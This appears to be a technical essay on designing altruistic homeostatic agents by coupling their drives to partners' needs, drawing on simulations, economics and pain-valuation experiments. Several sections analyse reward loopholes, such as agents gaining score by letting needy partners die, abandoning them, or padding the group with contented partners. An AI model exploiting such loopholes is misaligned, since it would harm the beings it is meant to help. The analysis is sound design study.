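A Possessor in High that passes food to a Partner in Low takes a 10 per cent risk to remove a certain deficit, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for it to help. When both are Low, whichever one doesn't get the food stays Low, so the Possessor gives it up only if the weight is above 1. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 lies between these two thresholds. By the one-step calculation, a Possessor that can see its Partner's state would make the same choices at 0.15 as at 0.95.

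### Sanyal's study and the switch at 0.91

A much smaller model makes the weight easier to isolate. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested an agent that doesn't learn. A hand-written controller simulates the available actions and picks the one with the best score for its own predicted internal state. Each agent has an energy level between 0 and 1, and its shortfall is its deficit, or zero if it has a surplus. The partner's shortfall enters through

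coupled shortfall = shortfall_self + λ shortfall_partner

where λ is the coupling weight. This is the case p = 1. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare.

In the one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, and a passive partner starts at 0.20. The agent can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. It switches from eating to passing at a λ of about 0.91, according to an exact calculation with its own scoring rule. In the second task, the agent stands in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. To help, the agent must fetch the food, carry it past the hazard and hand it over. It plans 10 steps ahead in an 18-step episode.

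Sanyal used the same four conditions as Yoshida and Man and found the same pattern. Agents without coupling never helped, even when they had access to the partner's energy, and agents with coupling always did.

| Final energy | Agent, no helping | Agent, helping | Partner, no helping | Partner, helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step task | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Corridor task | 0.745 | 0.605 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

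In the corridor, the coupled agent delivered the food at step 9. Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds, but the tasks are deterministic and every run came out the same, so the repetition adds no statistical evidence. The agents that only observed were bound to fail because, as Sanyal acknowledges, the partner's energy cannot affect the score when λ is zero.

Sanyal then disabled parts of the coupled agents. The agents still helped after a sham lesion, which left the coupling intact. They stopped helping in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed them a wrong value for the partner's energy. Switching off the coupling amounts to setting λ to zero, so that result was almost inevitable. The wrong-value lesion is more informative because it shows that helping requires a signal that tracks the partner's actual need, not just any extra signal in the coupling channel.

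The switch at 0.91 may occur because a meal of 0.25 takes the agent past its set point, so it can't use all the food itself. The threshold formula assumes that it can, and on that assumption an agent with p = 1 should refuse to help at any weight below 1.

Sanyal doesn't state the set point, but it is probably 0.70, judging by the corridor results. An unfed partner that starts at 0.20 and loses 0.01 per step ends at 0.02, which matches the reported value, and averages 0.105 over the 18 steps. A meal worth 0.25 halfway through raises the average to 0.23. The paper reports a "mutual viability" of 0.15 without helping and 0.3286 with it. If that measure is the partner's average energy divided by the set point, both values give a set point of 0.70.

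With that set point, eating leaves the agent with no shortfall and the partner with one of 0.51, a total of 0.51 λ. Passing leaves shortfalls of 0.16 and 0.26, a total of 0.16 + 0.26 λ. Passing is better when

λ > 0.16/0.25 = 0.64

A weight below 1 is enough because the agent can use only 0.16 of the meal, while the partner can use all 0.25. A set point of about 0.77 would move the switch to 0.91 but also put the two viabilities at 0.14 and 0.30.

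The linear shortfall explains why the switch falls below 1 but not why it falls at 0.91. The remaining difference probably comes from how the controller scores actions. It adds up predicted valence, arousal, a salience signal and an error in its energy budget, with weights of 2.0, −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4, rather than minimising the coupled shortfall directly. It also measures its own shortfall from an internal estimate of its energy, which it corrects step by step, so it may not register the whole surplus from the meal at once.

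If the agent had minimised squared shortfalls from the same starting point, it would have switched at a weight of 0.0256/0.1925, or 0.13, instead of 0.64. The exponent alone accounts for this drop, since the bodies and the food are the same. A λ of 0.91 in Sanyal's model and a w of 0.5 in Yoshida and Man's grid therefore can't be compared on one scale of altruism.

Sanyal also varied λ in the corridor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, under three metabolic loads that changed how much energy the agent used to live and move and how much it gained from food. Under low load, the agent helped at every value from 0.25 upwards, so the switch to helping lies between 0 and 0.25. The agent's own losses rose sharply at λ = 1. Under medium and high load, it did not rescue the partner at any value tested, and mutual viability stayed near 0.038 and 0.024 respectively.

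These failures may have little to do with the weight. Under the same reading of viability, with a set point of 0.70 and a start at 0.20, the partner would lose about 0.035 per step under medium load and 0.05 under high load. Its energy would reach zero at step 6 or step 4, before the food could arrive at step 9. Sanyal also describes a limit on feasibility that depends on load and the time available. A hungrier agent would have been a second obstacle, because once it can use the whole meal, a linear shortfall makes it refuse at every λ below 1, and the sweep stopped at 1. Running the sweep with squared shortfalls and a shorter corridor would separate the two explanations.

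### When the two bodies differ

The threshold ratio compares two deficits, which makes sense only if a unit of deficit means the same thing in both bodies. Identical simulated agents meet this condition by construction, but a large robot and a small one do not, and neither do a robot and a cat.

One remedy is to divide each deficit by that agent's lethal deviation, L, as a designer can do for the needs within one body. With f for the fraction of the way to death, the agent then gives a small unit of food when

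f_partner/f_self > (L_partner/(w L_self))^(1/(p−1))

At p = 2 and w = 0.5, a partner of the same size gets the food only when it is at least twice as far along its range as the agent, and a partner twice the size only when it is at least four times as far along. A partner half the size gets the food when the two are level, because one unit restores twice as large a share of its range. The rule sends food where each unit relieves the most danger. Normalising therefore favours small bodies, though a designer might expect it to treat all bodies alike. It also treats every agent's death as equally bad, which is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the measurements.

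Differences in efficiency raise a similar problem, even between bodies of the same size. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen objected that maximising total utility gives less income to a disabled person who gets less utility from each unit of it. Adding drives together can have the same effect. If illness lets a partner absorb only half of what it eats, w is in effect halved, and at p = 2 the threshold ratio rises from 2 to 4, so the sick partner has to be hungrier than a healthy one before it gets any food.

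A partner with four needs can build up a larger total drive than a partner with one, so an agent choosing which of them to rescue will tend to pick the one with more needs. Dividing each drive by its number of needs removes this advantage, but it makes food for the four-need partner count a quarter as much, even when its other three needs are satisfied. If the agent has one need, with p = 2 and w = 0.5, the four-need partner would have to be eight times as hungry as the agent, instead of twice, for the agent to give it food. The number of needs is also arbitrary, because a designer can record energy as one variable or as separate stores of sugar and fat, and that choice would change how readily the agent helps.

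Cross-inhibition within the partner's drive also distorts the agent's willingness to help. With n = m = 2 in each drive, a little food lowers the drive of a partner that is only hungry by 1 per unit, but lowers the drive of a partner with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 3 by 0.8 per unit. The agent is therefore less willing to feed the partner that is worse off.

The third option is to infer exchange rates from behaviour. A partner's choices between food and water reveal its need weights, and its choices between gambles reveal its curvature. Neither can reveal the scale of its drive, because doubling the entire drive function doubles its influence on the helper without changing any of the partner's choices.

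Economists have also faced this difficulty. John Harsanyi showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that, under certain conditions, a rational ranking of social outcomes must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Drives that are added together have the same form, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi thought people compare utilities by imagining themselves with another person's tastes and circumstances.

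*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gave an artificial agent a simple version of this exercise. The agent imagines swapping places with its partner to estimate the value of the partner's situation, then averages that value with its own. Its own value gets weight β, the selfishness parameter, and its partner's gets 1 − β, so (1 − β)/β corresponds to w. In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat, and either could harm the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned to survive more slowly, partly because removing the cat removed the only danger.

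The swap measures both agents on the robot's scale. This works for injuries that damage both, but it would represent hunger poorly if the robot ran on batteries. Bussmann and colleagues leave open which kinds of reward should carry over to which kinds of agent. Harsanyi's version would require the robot to know what the cat's needs are like for the cat, which is the information the robot lacks.

Sen argued in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) that comparisons needn't be exact to be useful, since some rankings hold across a range of possible exchange rates. If a designer believes that the partner's drive should count for somewhere between half and twice its nominal size, then with w = 0.5 and p = 2 the threshold ratio lies between 1 and 4. The agent should eat if the partner is less hungry than it is, and give if the partner is more than four times as hungry. For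 ratios between 1 and 4, the designer needs another rule.

A higher exponent p reduces the effect of misjudging the scale of the partner's drive. An error by a factor of c changes the threshold ratio by a factor of c^(1/(p−1)). Mistakenly doubling the scale divides the ratio by 4 at p = 1.5, by 2 at p = 2 and by 1.26 at p = 4. This is a reason to prefer a high exponent when nobody knows how two agents' drives compare, at least for decisions about food.

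### How people divide money

Economists have estimated a weight and an exponent for people, using payoffs in place of deficits. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller had 176 people divide tokens with a stranger. The tokens were often worth more to one player than to the other, so the price of giving varied. Most people's choices passed GARP, a test of whether choices are consistent with maximising some stable function. About half of the participants were selfish or nearly so, while others came close to equalising the two payoffs or maximising their total.

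For the people who fitted none of these patterns exactly, Andreoni and Miller estimated the function

U = (a π_self^ρ + (1 − a) π_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where π is a payoff. An extra dollar for the other person is then worth ((1 − a)/a)(π_self/π_other)^(1−ρ) times as much as an extra dollar for oneself. Set beside the drive function, (1 − a)/a plays the part of w and 1 − ρ the part of p − 1. The table converts their estimates. Its last column shows how many times larger a person's own payoff must be than the other's before a dollar for the other becomes worth more.

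| Closest pure pattern | Equivalent w | Equivalent p | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.32 | 1.38 | 20 |
| Equal payoffs | 0.53 | 2.35 | 1.6 |
| Largest total | 0.74 | 1.33 | 2.5 |

People close to maximising the total payoff put more weight on the stranger than people close to equalising payoffs, but they share less when each dollar they give up adds one dollar to the stranger's payoff. When each dollar given up adds three, they share more. Under the fitted functions, the stranger then receives about 11 times the giver's payoff in the first group and 1.4 times in the second. Ranking people's altruism by the weight alone would therefore fail, for the same reason it fails with artificial agents.

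In *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits fitted a function of this kind to each person separately. They found that both the weight and the exponent varied widely from person to person, so no single pair of values describes everyone's altruism.

Such estimates also depend on the choices participants are given. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let some participants take money from the other player as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave. A fitted weight may reflect what people think they are expected to do as well as how much they care about the other player.

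### What people pay to prevent pain

Experiments with pain give a very different weight. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of electric shocks that they or a stranger received. According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, a "decider" in each of 80 pairs made 150 to 160 secret choices between different combinations of money and shocks, knowing that a computer would carry out one of them. The decider always got the money. On average, deciders gave up 20p to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent one to the stranger. They wanted 30p to add a shock for themselves and 50p to add one for the stranger.

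To make the shocks comparable between people, the experimenters set them to each person's own pain threshold and told the deciders so. No measurement of behaviour can establish whether two people at their thresholds feel equal pain.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used the following model, shown here without its adjustment for loss aversion:

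value of switching = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a review of this work, reports that the model that described choices best has one harm-aversion parameter κ for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the stranger. The price of a shock is κ/(1 − κ), and the price for the stranger divided by the price for oneself acts like a coupling weight. Using the 2014 averages, this ratio is 2 for preventing shocks and 1.67 for adding them. The model is linear in the number of shocks, which corresponds to a curvature of 1. At that curvature, an agent with a weight above 1 always puts its partner first.

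People do not act that way in general. The 2014 participants donated only about 20 per cent of their winnings to charity. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* replicated the reluctance to profit from a stranger's pain, but found that people were unwilling to accept harm themselves for another's benefit. To copy this, a designer would need a separate coupling weight for each kind of need, and even then the drive function could not represent the difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one.

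The basic effect has been replicated in several later samples, though it was often smaller. In the 2015 study it appeared in both placebo groups (p = 0.043 and 0.023). People in the first group valued avoiding a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger, a ratio of 1.26. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which people chose the less harmful option on 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37 per cent when they were for themselves.

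In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) found that eighty people showed the usual hyperaltruistic preference when extra shocks brought them more money, but not when extra shocks saved them from losing money. In the loss condition, the parameters for self and other did not differ significantly. A drive function that depends only on final states of money and pain can't produce that change unless its set point for money moves.

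Drugs may shift the two parts of the tradeoff separately. Crockett and colleagues gave some people citalopram, which strengthens serotonin signalling, and the price of a shock rose from 35p to 60p for oneself and from 44p to 73p for the stranger. The ratio of the stranger's price to one's own barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.22. In a drive function, this would mean a larger need weight on pain in both bodies and an unchanged coupling weight. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, narrowed the gap between self and other, as a lower coupling weight would. The evidence that the two drugs affect this gap differently is weak, because the test comparing their effects was not significant (p = 0.152).

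Crockett and colleagues suggest that people value a stranger's pain above their own because they don't know how badly a given number of shocks will affect someone else, so they err on the side of caution to avoid imposing something intolerable. A homeostatic agent could show similar caution towards a partner whose deficit it can't see exactly, but only if p is above 2. This is because the expected value of passing a little food is proportional to the average of d_partner^(p−1), which uncertainty raises only when p is above 2. If the partner's deficit is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the agent should treat it as a known deficit of 3.6 at p = 3, 3 at p = 2 and 2.6 at p = 1.5. The grid task uses a squared drive, so uncertainty about the partner's hunger wouldn't change the agent's one-step choice.

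## Adding up the needs of several partners

With one partner, the price of helping depends on the coupling weight and the curvature. With several, it also depends on the rule the agent uses to combine their drives. The choice of rule can raise the price tenfold at the same weight. Yoshida and Man simulated only two agents at a time, as did Sanyal, and Bussmann and colleagues' algorithm considers a single other agent, so their results don't favour one rule over another. Most of the answers come from algebra, and experiments on charity add some evidence about people.

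### Sum, average and worst-off

Suppose an agent has N partners with drives D_1 to D_N. Three rules are

Sum: D = D_self + w (D_1 + … + D_N)

Average: D = D_self + (w/N)(D_1 + … + D_N)

Power mean: D = D_self + w [(D_1^q + … + D_N^q)/N]^(1/q)

The power mean is the average when q = 1. As q grows, it approaches the largest of the partners' drives, just as the drive within one body can approach its worst need. Bussmann and colleagues propose both the average and the maximum as extensions of their method. They call averaging explicitly utilitarian and say that attending only to the worst-off agent would approximate a suffering-focused utilitarianism.

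The exponent q matters when partners' needs are unequal. In one group, one partner has a drive of 10 and the other nine have none, while in a second group all ten have a drive of 3. The average drives are 1 and 3, so an averaging agent prefers the first group. The combined drives are 3.16 and 3 at q = 2, and 10 and 3 under the worst-off rule, so agents using either rule prefer the second group. The preference switches at about q = 1.91.

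Each partner's drive already contains an exponent. If D_j = d_j^p, a small amount of food is worth (d_1/d_2)^(pq − 1) times as much to partner 1 as to partner 2. With squared deficits (p = 2), food goes to the hungrier partner even under a plain sum (q = 1), and setting q = 2 raises the effective exponent to 4.

### What a crowd does to the price of helping

When an agent sums its partners' drives, its own drive carries 1/(1 + wN) of the total weight. At w = 0.5, that is one half with 2 partners and one sixth with 10. The share matters when one action affects everybody. If repairing a shared shelter lowers each of ten partners' drives by 1, the agent will accept a rise of up to 5 in its own drive. An agent that averages its partners' drives will accept a rise of at most 0.5, however many partners use the shelter.

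The same holds for self-sacrifice. At w = 0.5, a summing agent will accept a given harm to spare three partners the same harm, but an averaging agent won't accept it even to spare a thousand. William Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection in evolutionary biology also adds up benefits, with a weight of one half for each full sibling.

Giving a small amount of food to one partner is a different decision. The table shows how many times hungrier the partner must be than the agent for the agent to give the food, assuming ten partners, w = 0.5 and squared deficits.

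| Rule | Only one partner in need | All ten equally in need |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 6.3 | 20 |
| Power mean, q = 4 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Worst-off | 2 | No reward for feeding only one |

If the agent sums its partners' needs, the threshold ratio is the same as with a single partner. If it averages them, the weight is divided by ten, which makes the threshold ratio ten times higher. A higher curvature reduces this effect, and at p = 4 the averaging agent gives once the ratio reaches about 2.7.

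In the second column, all ten partners are equally hungry, so feeding one of them changes a power mean by a tenth of the change in that partner's drive, whatever the value of q. An agent with a high q therefore helps one starving partner readily, but in a famine it keeps almost all the food for itself. Leaving out the division by N reduces the problem. At q = 2, the ratios become 2 for a lone needy partner and 6.3 when all ten are in need.

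The worst-off rule also does badly when the agent can't help the worst-off partner. If one of ten partners has an incurable injury and a drive of 100, the agent gets no reward for feeding the other nine until one of them is even worse off. A moderate q weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. For example, at q = 2, if eight of the other nine are at their set points and the ninth has a drive of 4, fully relieving the ninth gives the agent a reward of only 0.013. The reward would be 0.63 if the tenth partner were well instead of injured.

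Economists have used division by the number of others too. Inequality aversion, as Collins, in *Distribution*, describes it, means that people dislike having less than others and may also dislike having more. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled it for n people as

U_i = x_i − [α/(n − 1)] × (sum of gaps above i) − [β/(n − 1)] × (sum of gaps below i)

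where x_i is person i's payoff. The division stops concern about inequality from swamping self-interest in a large group. It also makes a gift to one person harder to justify. If the richest person gives a dollar to someone poorer, the gap between those two shrinks by 2 dollars and each of the other n − 2 gaps shrinks by 1. The total reduction is n dollars, so the gift is worthwhile only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n. That is 0.5 with one other person and 0.91 with ten.

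### Do people give less when more people need help?

Experiments on "compassion fade", the tendency to feel and give less as the number of people in need rises, suggest that people don't simply add up needs. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (*Compassion Fade*, 2014) asked Swedish students to donate to one or more poor children, each identified by name and photograph. In Study 1a, 208 students said how much of 70 kronor they would give. They offered an average of 37.7 kronor when shown one child and 26.3 in total when shown two. In Study 1b, 168 students could give away money they had just earned, and the averages were 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two.

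In Study 2, 107 students each saw one, two and eight children at a time, and one randomly chosen decision counted for real money. The average gift was 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. In Study 3, with 131 students and hypothetical money, the averages were 31.8, 25.9 and 20.0 kronor.

To compare the rules, suppose a donor with no deficit gives N partners equal shares of something it needs. Each partner has a deficit of 10, w = 0.5 and drives are squared. Under the sum rule, the best total gift is 5/(1 + 0.5/N). Under the average rule it is (5/N)/(1 + 0.5/N²), and the worst-off rule gives the same answer because all the partners are equally hungry. The table shows each total as a percentage of the gift to one child.

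| Rule or study | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 120 | 141 |
| Average or worst-off | 100 | 67 | 19 |
| Study 1a, hypothetical | 100 | 70 | – |
| Study 1b, real | 100 | 88 | – |
| Study 2, one choice real | 100 | 94 | 86 |
| Study 3, hypothetical | 100 | 81 | 63 |

Gifts fell as the number of children rose, which the sum doesn't predict, but with eight children they fell much less than the average predicts. The power formula without the division by N lies between the two. In this example, a q of about 1.3 would fit Study 2 and about 1.7 would fit Study 3. But a donor's money isn't a bodily need, so the fit is weak evidence of which exponent people have.

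Gifts also depend on how donors group people. In Study 3, when the same eight children appeared in one photograph as a family, the average gift rose from 20.0 to 32.1 kronor, close to the average gift for a single child. For an averaging agent, this would be like counting eight partners as one. The designer of such an agent therefore has to decide what counts as a partner, because splitting a household into its members changes the weight on everyone else.

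Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the decline to feelings. In Study 2, activity in a cheek muscle used in smiling was highest when students saw one child, and this activity statistically accounted for the difference in donations. A drive function could reproduce the donation amounts without this mechanism.

The 559 Oregon students in Study 4 chose between two plans for dealing with a toxic train derailment. One plan would lead to 40 or 60 deaths and the other to none or 150, with equal chances in each case. About half chose the riskier plan, although its expected death toll was 75, compared with 50 for the other. Only 34 per cent chose it when its better outcome included the death of one named engineer. The share was 33 per cent with two named engineers and 40 per cent with three.

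A rule that adds up deaths can't explain why one death had such a large effect, but applying a curvature below 1 to the number of deaths comes closer. With a curvature of 0.5, the risky plan has the lower expected drive, and a single death in its better outcome removes more than half of that advantage. The name and portrait may also have had a separate effect, since the 150 other victims had neither.

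The evidence for compassion fade is weaker than the original results suggest. In Study 1b, the difference in real donations is significant only on a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.10. Earlier, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had found that people gave more to one identified sick child than to a group of eight. *The "identified victim" effect*, FORRT's replication atlas entry, lists a 2024 attempt by Majumder and colleagues to replicate one of Kogut and Ritov's studies, which failed. In the replication, people gave no more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one, and the effect of identification didn't depend on whether there was one victim or a group.

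A separate entry, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, records that Maier and colleagues failed to replicate the preference for identifiable over statistical victims. That result is about how a charity describes victims, not how many there are.

In *Compassion for all*, Meier (2023) argues that real online donations contradict compassion fade. Meier also notes that researchers have reversed the effect by showing people several appeals with different numbers of victims side by side. People may therefore neglect numbers mainly when they have nothing to compare them with. An agent with a fixed drive function can't reproduce that reversal, because it scores each outcome the same whether it considers the outcome alone or next to another.

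### Arrivals, departures and deaths

So far the group's membership has been fixed. If a partner can join, leave or die, the agent's drive may change even though nobody's condition has improved. Because a drive is never negative, removing a partner from the sum can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

Suppose an agent has three partners with drives of 9, 1 and 1, and w = 0.5. The table shows the reward for each event if the agent simply recalculates its drive with the new membership.

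| Event | Sum | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner at 9 dies | +4.50 | +1.33 | +4.00 |
| A partner at 1 leaves | +0.50 | −0.67 | 0 |
| A partner at 0 arrives | 0 | +0.46 | 0 |
| A partner at 2 arrives | −1.00 | +0.21 | 0 |

With squared drives, feeding the hungriest partner one unit would lower its drive from 9 to 4 and give the summing agent a reward of 2.5, whereas the partner's death would give it 4.5. The agent also minimises a running sum of later drives, which a living partner adds to whenever it is hungry and a dead one does not. A summing agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to avoid needy partners, leave them or let them die.

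An agent that averages needs also has an incentive to add contented partners. Each one lowers the average and reduces the weight on everyone else, so the agent can improve its score without feeding anyone. Even adding a hungry partner improves the score if that partner is less hungry than the average.

Philosophers have met these problems in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that the total view leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But the average view can favour adding miserable people to a world whose inhabitants are even more miserable. Bossert and Donaldson (1999)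 survey how utilitarian principles extend to variable populations.

For a fixed population, the two views rank outcomes the same way, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order. The drive functions above still differ, because the average doesn't include the agent's own drive. If the agent divided the whole expression, including its own drive, by N + 1, it would make the same choices as a summing agent as long as nobody joined or left.

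A sum of drives counts only suffering, so an empty world gets the best possible score. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart made this objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that the only aim is to minimise suffering. He pointed out that this view would require a ruler with a suitable weapon to destroy humanity painlessly.

One possible repair is to subtract a credit c from the drive of each living partner, so that each contributes D_j − c to the sum. This resembles critical-level utilitarianism, in which adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds a set level. No fixed credit works in every case. Suppose a partner dies at a drive of 100. If c is below 100, the agent still gains from the death of any partner whose drive exceeds c. If c is 100, each partner near death, with a deficit of 9.9, lowers the total slightly, so 503 such partners score better than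 ten with no needs. This is the repugnant conclusion again, and it matters if the agent can influence how many partners it has.

### Penalties, rosters and the end of an episode

A penalty for each death avoids rewarding the agent for acquiring partners. When a partner dies, its drive drops out of the sum, which rewards the agent by w times the partner's drive at death. The penalty must at least cancel this reward, so with w = 0.5 and death at a drive of 100, it must be at least 50. A penalty of exactly 50 makes the death as bad for the agent as the partner staying at the point of death forever. If keeping the partner alive in that state takes any food or effort, the agent would still do better to let it die, so the penalty needs to be more than 50.

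A fixed roster stops an agent from walking away from a partner before the partner dies, which the penalty doesn't do. The designer lists the partners at the start, and each stays on the list whether or not the agent can see it. A dead partner keeps its final drive, or the maximum drive if the designer prefers. Bussmann and colleagues note that empathy with several others is more complicated when agents come and go from view. With a roster, the agent would have to estimate the needs of partners it can't see.

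Calculating reward only from partners present both before and after each step would prevent a sudden gain when a partner dies, but it would let the agent exploit absences. If a partner leaves with no deficit and returns with a drive of 9, the agent receives no penalty for the rise but gains a reward of 4.5 for feeding the partner back to zero. It could gain this reward again each time the partner left fed and returned hungry. A roster prevents this by penalizing the agent for any rise in drive during the absence.

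A roster also creates a moral problem, because the agent gives newcomers no weight until the designer adds them. If the agent can influence who is added, it again has a reason to keep needy strangers off the roster.

Simulations of coupled agents differ in how they handle death. Yoshida and Man end the episode when either agent fails, which scores the same as staying in the final state forever, so an agent can't escape its partner's drive by letting the partner die. In Sanyal's corridor, the actor's episode continues after the partner dies, a choice Sanyal made to keep termination from creating hidden incentives. By his equations, energy stops falling at zero and the partner's shortfall stays at its maximum, so the dead partner's need still counts, as it would with a roster.

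The robot in Bussmann and colleagues' study earns 1 for every step it keeps operating, up to 500 steps. When it harms the cat, the cat leaves and the episode continues. If the episode ended instead, even a completely selfish robot would have a hidden incentive to protect the cat, to keep earning reward, and an observer might mistake its behavior for empathy. Sanyal's rule is therefore safer for testing whether coupling causes help.

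Ending the episode when a partner dies creates another problem when there are many partners, because one death freezes everyone's drive. Suppose nine partners are at their set points, a tenth is about to die at a drive of 1, and food is about to become scarce. The agent could keep all ten alive through the shortage with a drive of 0.3 each, for a total of 3. If it lets the tenth die now, the episode ends with a total of 1, so an agent that minimizes the total prefers the death. If the episode continued and the dead partner still counted as 1, the other nine would reach 0.3 each during the shortage and bring the total to 3.7, so the agent would keep all ten alive.

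Episodes also get shorter as the group grows, which leaves less time to learn how to help. If each agent has an independent 0.001 chance of dying at each step, the first death comes after about 500 steps on average with two agents and about 91 with eleven.

### When partners respond to each other

Coupling can run in both directions. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field, each agent adds half of the other's own drive. The other's own drive doesn't include its concern for the first agent, so no feedback loop arises at any weight. A designer might prefer an agent to respond to its partner's total drive, T, which does include that concern. For two agents,

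T_1 = D_1 + w T_2

T_2 = D_2 + w T_1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

T_1 = (D_1 + w D_2)/(1 − w²)

The partner still counts w times as much as the agent itself, so choices about food don't change. But both drives are now larger by a factor of 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 at w = 0.5 and 5.26 at w = 0.9, so a fixed penalty for effort matters proportionally less.

The factor comes from feedback between the two agents. A rise of 1 in one agent's drive adds w to its partner's total, which adds w² to the first agent's total, and so on. The feedback dies away only if w is below 1. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss examples by the economist David Pearce in which it doesn't die away. If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's utility, the equations have no solution. If each person's utility is their own consumption x plus twice the other's utility,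 the only solution gives the first person a utility of −(x_1 + 2x_2)/3, and likewise for the second. Both people would then be better off consuming less, even though they enjoy consuming and care about each other.

Written in terms of the drives, a weight of 2 gives T_1 = −(D_1 + 2D_2)/3. An agent that minimised T_1 would try to make both bodies as hungry as possible.

Larger groups reach the limit sooner. If each agent has N partners and adds up their total drives, then

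T_i = D_i + w (sum of the other agents' totals)

Adding these equations for all N + 1 agents gives

sum of all totals = (sum of all own drives)/(1 − wN)

The echo dies away only if wN is below 1. If agents responded to each other's totals, Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 would therefore be too high with three agents, and with eleven, each round of the echo would multiply the drives by 5. If the agents average instead, N cancels and any w below 1 is stable, as it is under the worst-off rule.

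In *Optimal Provision of Public Goods with Altruistic Individuals*, Ley considers three people who each give full weight to the others' total utility. Each person's utility then equals minus half the sum of the other two people's private utilities, so nobody cares about their own consumption and everybody wants the others to have less. Ley remarks that a planner could maximise welfare by destroying the economy's resources.

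With more than two agents, mutual coupling also changes how much each partner's own drive counts relative to the agent's. Solving the equations shows that it counts w/(1 − w(N − 1)) times as much.

| Partners per agent, N | Coupling weight w | Actual weight on each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | No stable solution |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

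The agent cares about each partner directly and also through the others who care about that partner, so the actual weight on each partner's needs is higher than w. As wN approaches 1, the actual weight also approaches 1, and every agent values the others' needs nearly as much as its own. At p = 2, a designer who set w to 0.4 in a group of three would expect a threshold ratio of 2.5 but get 1.5.

The weights don't have to be equal. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) uses dominant-diagonal matrices to study when interdependent utilities lead to a unique utility function over allocations. For drives, the system is stable if each agent's weights on the others add up to less than 1, but this condition isn't always necessary. With two agents, only the product of the weights has to be below 1, so one can have a weight of 3 on the other if the other's weight on it is 0.2.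 If concern runs only one way, as from a robot to a cat that ignores it, there is no loop and any weight is stable.

Stable coupling doesn't guarantee that agents will help efficiently. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal (nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse) in games where other people's actions affect a player only through those people's payoffs. They also assume that payoffs respond continuously to one another and have a single, stable solution. Giving food violates the condition on actions because the gift directly changes the recipient's body.

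Suppose two helpers with no deficit can feed a partner with a deficit of 10, using squared drives and a weight of 0.5 on the partner's own drive. If each chooses its best gift given what the other gives, both give 2.5 units and end with a drive of 18.75. If both gave 3.33 units, each would have a drive of 16.67, but neither gains by giving more on its own, because each ignores the benefit to the other helper. Gifts are larger when helpers respond to the others' total drives. With a weight of 0.4, each gives 2.86 units, compared with 2.22 if it responds to the others' own drives.

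## Checking which tradeoffs an agent actually makes

A drive function determines the best policy, but a trained agent follows whatever policy its learning algorithm found, so a designer who has chosen the exponents and weights still has to measure the agent's choices.

### Why behaviour can depart from the formula

An agent's score may include terms other than its drive. In the one-step task at λ = 0.95, Sanyal splits the score difference between passing the food and eating it into parts. Valence contributes −0.100, body-budget error −0.031 and arousal +0.208, so passing scores 0.077 higher. The body-budget error is the coupled shortfall, and its negative contribution means the controller predicts a larger shortfall after passing than after eating. The agent still passes the food because doing so lowers its arousal. Estimating λ on the assumption that this agent minimises its coupled shortfall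 would therefore give the wrong value.

Learning also introduces errors. The networks in Yoshida and Man's simulations sample each action from a probability distribution, and in two of the three tasks the training includes a small bonus for keeping those choices random. Agents also get little training in states they rarely reach. An agent that keeps itself well fed rarely experiences severe hunger, so it extrapolates from milder cases when it is severely hungry.

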